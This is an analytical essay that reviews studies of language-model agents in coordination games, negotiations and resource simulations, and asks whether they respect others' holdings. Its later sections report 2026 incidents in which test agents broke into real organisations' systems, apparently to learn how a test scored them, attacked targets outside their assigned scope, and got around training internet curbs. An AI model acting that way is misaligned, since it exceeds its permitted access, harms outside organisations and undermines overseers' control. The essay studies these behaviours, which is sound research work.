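A shared view of ownership helps rivals avoid a fight only if each can predict what the other will do. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models coordination questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question lists a few options, such as five different times in the week. Under one instruction players pick an option, and under another they score only if a partner picks the same one.

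The *coordination index* is the probability that two players drawn at random made the same choice. If *n* players answer and *m* of them choose a particular option, that option adds *m*(*m* − 1)/[*n*(*n* − 1)] to the index. If six of ten players choose Saturday night and four choose Friday lunchtime, the index is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or 0.47. Aharon and colleagues multiply the index by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. With five options, the example above scores 2.33 and perfect agreement scores 5.

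The average scores for people and two families of models were:

| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, just pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match your partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, just pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match your partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Models in the same family often gave the same answer even when they had no reason to, so trying to match a partner raised their scores only a little. People started close to random choice and improved much more. This suggests that the models coordinated largely by being alike, while people managed it by thinking about what someone else would expect. (Aharon and colleagues conclude that people clearly outperformed the models in Nottingham, although the contest looks much closer in these family averages.)

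Some of the models' mistakes came from choosing a different focal point than people did. People trying to match a partner overwhelmingly chose "win money" over champagne, chocolate, a trophy or nothing, while models most often chose chocolate. When the options were 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list.

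These differences matter when people and models have to match each other's answers. When Aharon and colleagues combined people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the score for matching a partner was lower than for people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. Telling the model to answer as someone from the same city reduced these gaps to 0.09 and 0.49. Goldstein worried that humans and AI systems might have no focal points in common. These results suggest a milder problem, that they share many focal points but each sometimes mispredicts which one the other will choose.

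Aharon and colleagues ran two GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning settings and found that coordination did not clearly improve with more reasoning and sometimes declined. The larger model often worked through an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on its list, which was a poor way to match anyone because the order of the options varied. At the high setting, when told to think like someone from Nottingham, it often chose 1978, the year the city's football club Nottingham Forest won the league.

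Schelling's theory suggests why extra reasoning can hurt. A player who thinks longer finds more reasons an option could stand out, and so has more candidates to choose from. More capable AI negotiators might likewise find good arguments for many different borders without getting any better at guessing which one the other side expects.

### Dividing discs on a table

In the Bargaining Table game, the two players want different outcomes. Each has a home square on a nine-by-nine board, which also holds several discs. Without talking, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree about a disc, the player they both named gets its value. If they disagree, each loses 20 per cent of the disc's value.

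In one of the games, Blue's home is near two discs worth 3 each, and Yellow's is near discs worth 3, 2 and 1. If both players follow the nearest-player rule, leaving each disc to the player whose home is closest, each gets 6. If both claim everything, each loses 2.4. If Blue claims everything while Yellow follows the rule, Blue gets 4.8 and Yellow loses 1.2. Like the owner-respecting rule, the nearest-player rule is stable because a player who breaks it alone does worse.

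But claiming a disc near your rival's home raises your expected score if your rival would let you have it more than one time in seven. Aharon and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study of students, in which a program that claimed every disc earned 37 or 40 points over ten games, depending on its seat. A program that followed the nearest-player rule earned 32 or 37 in the same seats. The program that claimed every disc also left its human partners about 11 points worse off than if they had never played.

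Aharon and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B behaved most like the program that followed the nearest-player rule. Two people together earned 51 points over the ten games, while a person and a language model together earned about 61. When told to maximise its own payoff, GPT-oss-120B earned slightly less than without the instruction, and its human partners lost almost nothing. The model therefore stayed restrained under at least a mild push towards selfishness, in a game where claiming everything would have earned it more points.

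This result is some evidence that a language model can respect a rule that links things to people, as Isoni and colleagues' human players did. However, the payoffs don't show how often the model gave each disc to the nearest player. The players are also equally strong and neither starts with a disc, so the game doesn't test whether the model would leave a disc alone if its owner could no longer defend it.

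### Haggling over a house

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied unequal bargaining positions more directly. In their scenario, a seller asks $240,000 for a house but would take $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Neither knows the other's limit. Shah and colleagues ran 100 negotiations with each of four small OpenAI models, using the same model on both sides, and compared them with earlier negotiations between people.

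An S-shaped curve, *y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*), describes each side's offers, where *x* counts the turns and *y* is the offer. The middle of the curve, *d*, is that side's *anchor*, the price around which its offers move. *b* is half the total distance its offers move, and *a* and *c* determine how fast and when the side concedes.

When people negotiated in ordinary language, their anchors were between $229,500 and $230,500, and their median price was $230,000, the midpoint of the bargaining range. As a buyer, every model anchored at $225,000, the lowest price the seller would accept. The models' median prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500.

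Shah and colleagues then changed the two sides' leverage. A strong seller was in no hurry and had plenty of interest in the house, while a weak seller needed to sell during a recession. A strong buyer had other houses to choose from, while a weak buyer had young children and no other leads. The median prices, in thousands of dollars, hardly followed these changes:

| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
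|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

Three of the models reached the same price whether the seller was strong or weak, and o4-mini got almost $9,000 more for the weak seller than for the strong one. In some cases, details about the house and recent local sales affected the price more than leverage did. Without them, GPT-4.1-mini's price fell from $232,500 to $225,000 for both sellers, although neither side's limit had changed.

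This experiment provides only weak evidence that models are worse than people at using leverage. People negotiated only in the original version, so we don't know how they would have responded to a recession or an impatient family. Each side's limit also stayed the same in every scenario, so the set of acceptable prices never changed. The buyers' instructions in the leverage scenarios named $225,000 as the target price, so a model that anchored on that price may have been following its instructions.

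### Stronger models respond to leverage

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including much stronger ones such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a payment for up to ten rounds. Liang and Xu varied each side's leverage by changing how much it lost from delay. After each round, a deal was worth 90 per cent of its previous value to a patient side, but only 40 per cent to a very impatient one.

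In the standard theory of alternating offers, the side that loses less by waiting gets more. If both sides know everything relevant, the first to propose should get a share of (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is the fraction of value it keeps each round and δ₂ is its opponent's. A very impatient buyer who opens against a patient seller should therefore get 0.1/0.64, or about 16 per cent.

Liang and Xu used a version of the theory in which only the buyer knows how high demand will be. It predicts that buyers get on average about 13 per cent of the gains when the seller is much more patient, and about 91 per cent when the buyer is. Buyers played by the models got 40.2 and 70.9 per cent. Their share therefore rose by about 31 percentage points, roughly two-fifths of the predicted 78. People in Anbarci and Feltovich's experiments also responded to changes in leverage only about half as much as predicted,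 although the two designs are too different for a close comparison.

The difference from Shah and colleagues' results may be due as much to how the prompts described leverage as to the models' capability. Liang and Xu gave both sides exact figures for their losses from delay, whereas Shah and colleagues described leverage in words. Patience affected the split even among Liang and Xu's weakest models, which included GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models in the house negotiations. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that current models ignore leverage.

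The models' capability affected how they divided the gains even when both sides' patience stayed the same. GPT-5.2 got 52 per cent of the gains when it bought from the weaker GPT-5-mini, but GPT-5-mini got only 35 per cent when they swapped roles. This pattern didn't hold across companies. Alibaba's strongest model was far more capable than GPT-5-mini, yet it kept only 27 per cent when it sold to the strongest models from OpenAI and Google. A party that upgrades its AI negotiator might therefore improve its terms without becoming any more likely to win a war, but it can't count on this against another company's model.

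Neither negotiation study shows whether models respect possession. In Liang and Xu's game, neither side held a share of the gains beforehand, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. In the house negotiations, the seller owned the house, but the buyer had no way to take it.

An agent that ignored leverage could resemble one that respected possession, since both might keep to an old division after power had shifted. In the valley example, A would rather fight than keep 30 per cent once its chance of winning reaches 0.5. An AI agent that ignored this shift and kept offering A 30 per cent on B's behalf could cause a war that a better negotiator would have avoided.

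### The missing experiment

No experiment with language models seems to have made one side stronger after both were used to a division, although an obscure one may exist. That experiment is also missing for people. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) comes closer than the bargaining studies because its agents could go to war. Across four models, 65 per cent of the basic games ended in war, as did 81 per cent of games with more players. When the agents knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. But the study varied the number of players, the end date and communication, not who held what or which side was stronger.

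A better test could adapt the valley example. Agent A would hold 30 per cent of a resource, such as computing time, and agent B would hold 70 per cent. In each of 20 rounds, either could leave the division alone, propose another or attack. The experimenters would tell both agents that A had a 30 per cent chance of winning a fight and that each side would lose a tenth of the resource by fighting. They would then raise A's chance of winning to 35 per cent in some groups, where A still wouldn't gain by attacking, and to 60 per cent in others, where it would.

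Another set of agents would face the same odds with no existing division, and would have to divide the resource from scratch. Without this comparison, we couldn't tell respect for possession from indifference to strength. The likely results under four explanations are:

| What drives the agents | A's chance rises to 35% | A's chance rises to 60% | No existing division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for possession | They keep 30–70 | They keep 30–70 | Stronger agents get more |
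| Indifference to strength | They keep 30–70 | They keep 30–70 | Strength makes no difference |
| Calculation of gains from fighting | They keep 30–70 | A demands at least 50% or attacks | Stronger agents get more |
| Preference for equal shares | They move towards 50–50 | They move towards 50–50 | They choose 50–50 |

A might keep to the old division at 60 per cent because it expects B to defend the old line, or because it considers taking B's share wrong whatever B does. To find out which, the experimenters could tell A that other agents in B's position had started giving way. A should then demand more if it had been relying on the old line as a focal point, but not if it objected to taking B's share.

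In some groups, the experimenters could replace A with a more capable model partway through instead of announcing new odds. This would more closely resemble a real gain in AI capability, because B would have to estimate how much stronger A had become.

The experimenters should shuffle the order of the options, since models sometimes just choose the first one. They should also avoid the wording of well-known games, because those games are probably in the models' training data and the models might repeat the textbook answer. They would also need many different models. Xiao and colleagues found that answers from different models typically differed about 1.8 times as much as repeated answers from the same one, so we would learn much less from a hundred runs of a single model than from a hundred participants.

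## Whether AI agents respect others' holdings when they act

Xiao and colleagues asked models who owns a thing, but a model's answer doesn't show whether it would leave the thing alone when taking it would help. Two other kinds of evidence show more directly how agents act. Researchers have built simulated worlds in which artificial agents can take things from one another, and in 2026 AI agents that companies were testing broke into other organisations' real computer systems.

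### Possession among simpler agents

In 1995, long before language models could act as agents, Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi described simple programs that moved around a grid, ate food to gain strength and could attack one another while eating. In one version, each agent owned the food that appeared near it, and others couldn't attack it while it ate that food. This version had fewer attacks, less inequality and stronger agents on average than versions in which agents attacked whenever the alternatives took more effort, or attacked anyone no stronger than themselves.

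Flentge, Polani and Uthmann (2001), in *Modelling the Emergence of Possession Norms using Memes*, review this work and two less encouraging sequels. In the first, only half the population respected ownership, and these agents became the weakest because the others could take from them without losing anything themselves. They did almost as well as their rivals only if they stopped respecting cheats' ownership and told their neighbours who the cheats were. In the second, where stronger agents inherited more and their food grew back faster, respect for ownership increased inequality, presumably because it protected the strong agents' head start.

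The agents in Flentge and colleagues' simulation had to gather sugar to survive. An agent could mark a patch of land that no other agent had marked, and some agents followed a rule to leave marked land alone, which others could pick up by imitation. A population was much more likely to survive if its members respected the marks, but each agent that respected them did worse in the short run. Punishing trespassers kept the rule from dying out as long as the punisher lost nothing by it. When punishers did lose something, each agent did better by leaving the punishing to others.

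The programmers had supplied both the marks and the rule, but Perolat and colleagues (2017) supplied neither in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Their agents learned by trial and error to collect apples, which grew back only if some were left nearby. Each agent could also fire a beam that removed another from the game for a while, though this earned no reward in itself. The agents first became so good at collecting that they stripped the patches bare. Later they learned to use the beam on competitors, and the apples lasted longer. Where walls left a patch with a single entrance, one agent could guard it and remove any others that came, which made incomes more unequal. The guard excluded the others by force, so this was not a case of agents respecting a holder.

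### Taking energy from a neighbour

Language model agents enter such a world already trained on a great deal of text about property, theft and survival. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put two agents next to each other on a grid with no food. Each had 20 units of energy and lost at least one per turn. Either could share its energy, or kill the other and take its energy, which would let it survive at most about 20 more turns. The researchers gave the agents no goal in the prompt, but told them that agents without energy die and that they could "attack and kill" others.

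GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and two Gemini 2.5 models attacked in half. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent.

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as a survival instinct, but the evidence is weak. They don't state how many trials they ran, though their averages and spreads are consistent with six per model. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. A gap that large would appear by chance about 8 per cent of the time if the sentence had no effect. All eight models are also more than a year old.

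The owner-respecting rule works because owners fight back, but the victim in this trial had no way to defend itself. The trial therefore shows what some models do to a defenceless neighbour when both are about to die. Claude 3.5 Haiku's generosity isn't respect for possession either, since it was giving away its own energy.

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, found much less aggression among five small open models. Their agents earned energy by answering exam questions and used it up with every word they generated. The researchers ran each version five times for up to 30 rounds. In one version the agents could sabotage one another using little energy, but they rarely did so, even when the prompt told them to maximise their own energy. They were sometimes self-serving in subtler ways, such as recommending that other agents do things that would benefit the agent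 giving the advice. When the researchers changed one sentence of the goal, telling agents to maximise the group's energy instead, the agents gave away their own energy to revive others that had run out, sometimes until they ran out themselves.

### Claims to territory

In *TerraLingua* (2026), some agents claimed land. Its world starts with 20 agents, all running on the same open model from DeepSeek, and lasts for up to 3,000 steps. The agents eat, age, reproduce, give or take energy, and leave written notes for others. The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each and had other language models read the logs and count different kinds of behaviour.

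One agent left a note that began "This area is under my control" and warned trespassers. Such claims were rare, and even the version with the most had only about one for every 18 agents. Groups in that version also had the most territorial conflict, and some agents repeatedly took energy from others that entered an area they were defending.

Food in that version was plentiful and evenly spread. DeScioli and Wilson's human players, by contrast, developed an ownership convention when food lay in patches but not when it was spread out. *TerraLingua* suggests that well-fed agents could defend an area because they didn't need to cooperate to survive. These agents also remembered the previous 20 steps rather than just one. Longer memory alone can't explain the result, because agents with the same memory and scarce food were less territorial. It may, however, have contributed in combination with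 plentiful food.

Individual agents were most aggressive in a version where they could write notes but not read them. This could mean that visible claims prevent fights, as Schelling's theory would predict. However, the agents also used notes to share food locations and plan together, so being unable to read them may have caused conflict in other ways. Counts of claims and conflicts also don't measure how often an intruder saw a claim and left, which is what a possession rule requires.

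### Agents with more power than the rest

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent more power than three others. Four copies of a model share a fund of $120. Each takes some every round, and whatever remains doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the fund collapses. In the equal version, all four choose at once and each may take up to $30. In the "boss" version, one agent has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the "king" version, the last agent may take everything that is left.

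Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models. Adding a boss reduced the share of runs in which the fund lasted all 12 rounds by 34.5 per cent on average, and adding a king reduced it by 72.7 per cent. GPT-5's fund survived every run among equals or with a boss, but collapsed in every run with a king, after 3.8 rounds on average.

A king that takes everything at once earns less over the whole game than one that holds back. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains. Suppose the other three take $15 each, leaving $75. If the king also takes $15, it earns 5 + 15 = 20 and the fund recovers, so it can earn 240 over 12 rounds. If it takes all $75, it earns 25 once. As king, GPT-4o-mini took 96 per cent of what remained on average, and its fund lasted one round. Yet when Borah separately tested models on whether grabbing or waiting earns more over several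 rounds, all six that took the test got at least 92 per cent right.

GPT-4o and o3 were more restrained as kings. In runs that lasted to the end, they took little at first and then a large share in the final round. A selfish but patient king would do the same, because in the last round 25 is better than 20 and there is no future income to protect. Their restraint may have had little to do with the other agents' claims. The fund was also common property, so the game doesn't test whether a strong agent would leave a weak one's holdings alone.

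In *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), each of nine agents had its own land and food. The agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, and could farm, trade or rob one another. The victim of a robbery could resist or concede. If it conceded, the robber became its permanent superior and would protect it from other robbers in return. The agents eventually all came under a single superior. Across 85 runs, robbery attempts then fell from 39 per cent of all actions to 4 per cent.

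This may not show growing respect for possession, because subordinates could not refuse when their superior robbed them. They held their land by permission, like the weak creatures Hume imagined. Robbers also tried again sooner after a victim conceded than after one resisted, so conceding seems to have encouraged more robbery. The simulation provides little evidence about large inequalities, because strength had only a small effect on who won fights. An agent two standard deviations stronger than another would beat it only about 60 per cent of the time.

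### Norms that the designers supplied

These simulations differ in how much of the agents' behaviour their designers had already written into the rules or the prompt:

| Simulation | What the designers supplied | What the agents contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Flentge and colleagues | Marks on land and a rule to respect them | Spreading the rule or letting it die out |
| Dai and colleagues | Self-interest, robbery and a contract of submission | Choosing when to rob and when to submit |
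| Masumori and Ikegami | The power to kill, and death at zero energy | Attacking, sharing or doing neither |
| Hansen and colleagues | A selfish or a shared goal | Self-serving advice, and gifts that cost the giver its survival |
| *TerraLingua* | The power to take energy and, in most versions, personality traits | Territorial claims, written warnings and rules for sharing |
| Borah | The king's powers and the payoffs | How much to take |

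The territorial claims in *TerraLingua* are the best candidate for a possession norm that emerged on its own, since no rule mentioned territory. But the agents' personality traits included dominance, which the designers added partly to offset the cooperative habits that models learn in training. The agents had also learned about property from human writing, so they didn't invent the idea of claiming territory, even if nobody prompted them to do it. None of the reported results shows language model agents settling on the owner-respecting rule without help.

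### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its own agents had probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what it believed was isolation.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test scored them, rather than to steal its answers.

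This motive explains why the agents wanted to get in, but it doesn't show whether they recognised that they had no right to. The roughly 500 agents that didn't join would be important evidence if they had held back because the systems belonged to someone else, but they may equally have had no opportunity or been busy with something else.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during hacking tests dating back to April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency (July 2026) in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The tests were misconfigured, so an agent instructed to attack a practice target might have mistaken a real system for part of the exercise. In that case, it would have failed to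 recognise the boundary rather than decided to ignore it. By early September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

We can't turn these incident counts into rates without knowing how many tests the companies ran. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports rates that the UK AI Security Institute measured in a fully simulated network. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assigned scope, in 29.2 per cent of runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent.

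OpenAI's filters against misuse for hacking were off, so these rates don't describe the product that customers use. The rates also count only completed attacks, so Astra may have been more willing than Sol to leave its assigned scope, or it may have tried about as often and succeeded more. The result is the same for the system's owner, but only greater willingness would show that Astra, the newer model, had less respect for other people's boundaries.

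Agents have also crossed boundaries in training. Press Trust of India (September 2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that an agent got around limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. This broke OpenAI's restrictions, but using a chatbot is very different from breaking into somebody's system.

### Why a task can outweigh a boundary

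The animal model helps explain why an agent in such a test might not respect a boundary. The less an intruder has to lose, the smaller the chance of winning it needs to make an attack worthwhile. If an agent pursues only its score and loses nothing when an owner catches it, almost any chance of success is enough, much as it is for Grafen's animals without territories. Such an agent would need another reason to hold back, such as a penalty that lowers its score or a trained aversion to trespassing.

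The incidents are strong evidence that agents can cross a boundary in pursuit of a task, but weak evidence about how they would treat an existing division of holdings with a rival. Hugging Face and the agents weren't bargaining over who should hold what, and neither could make the other an offer. The owner of a computer system also usually still has it after someone breaks in or copies its contents. An agent that breaks in to learn about a test might not want to take over the company's property.

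Hacking tests are also an unusual setting, since the agents are instructed to attack something. People tend to report the break-ins rather than the times an agent could have entered a system but turned back. The cichlid study that left out peaceful retreats had the same problem. Companies could learn a lot by searching their logs for both and publishing how often agents turned back.

### Telling respect for possession from other kinds of restraint

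An agent that stops short of interfering with others' holdings may be obeying an instruction, avoiding a penalty or just being cautious. To show that it treats possession as a reason to give way, experimenters would have to change only who holds the thing.

Suppose an agent needs more computing time and can use an idle machine. In some runs a notice marks the machine as free for anyone, and in others as reserved by another agent. The machine is equally useful and easy to reach in both cases, no instruction forbids using it, and the agent knows it won't be punished for doing so. If the agent uses the machine in 90 per cent of the runs where it is free and 20 per cent of those where it is reserved, the reservation accounts for the 70-point gap. An agent that rarely used the machine in either case would be showing caution rather than respect for the reservation.

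The experimenters should then swap the roles, as Kummer did with his baboons, to rule out a fixed difference in strength or boldness. They could also give whichever agent arrives second the power to evict the first. If the second agent badly needed the computing time and still left the machine alone, but took an unreserved machine in the same situation, it would be giving way because of possession despite being stronger.
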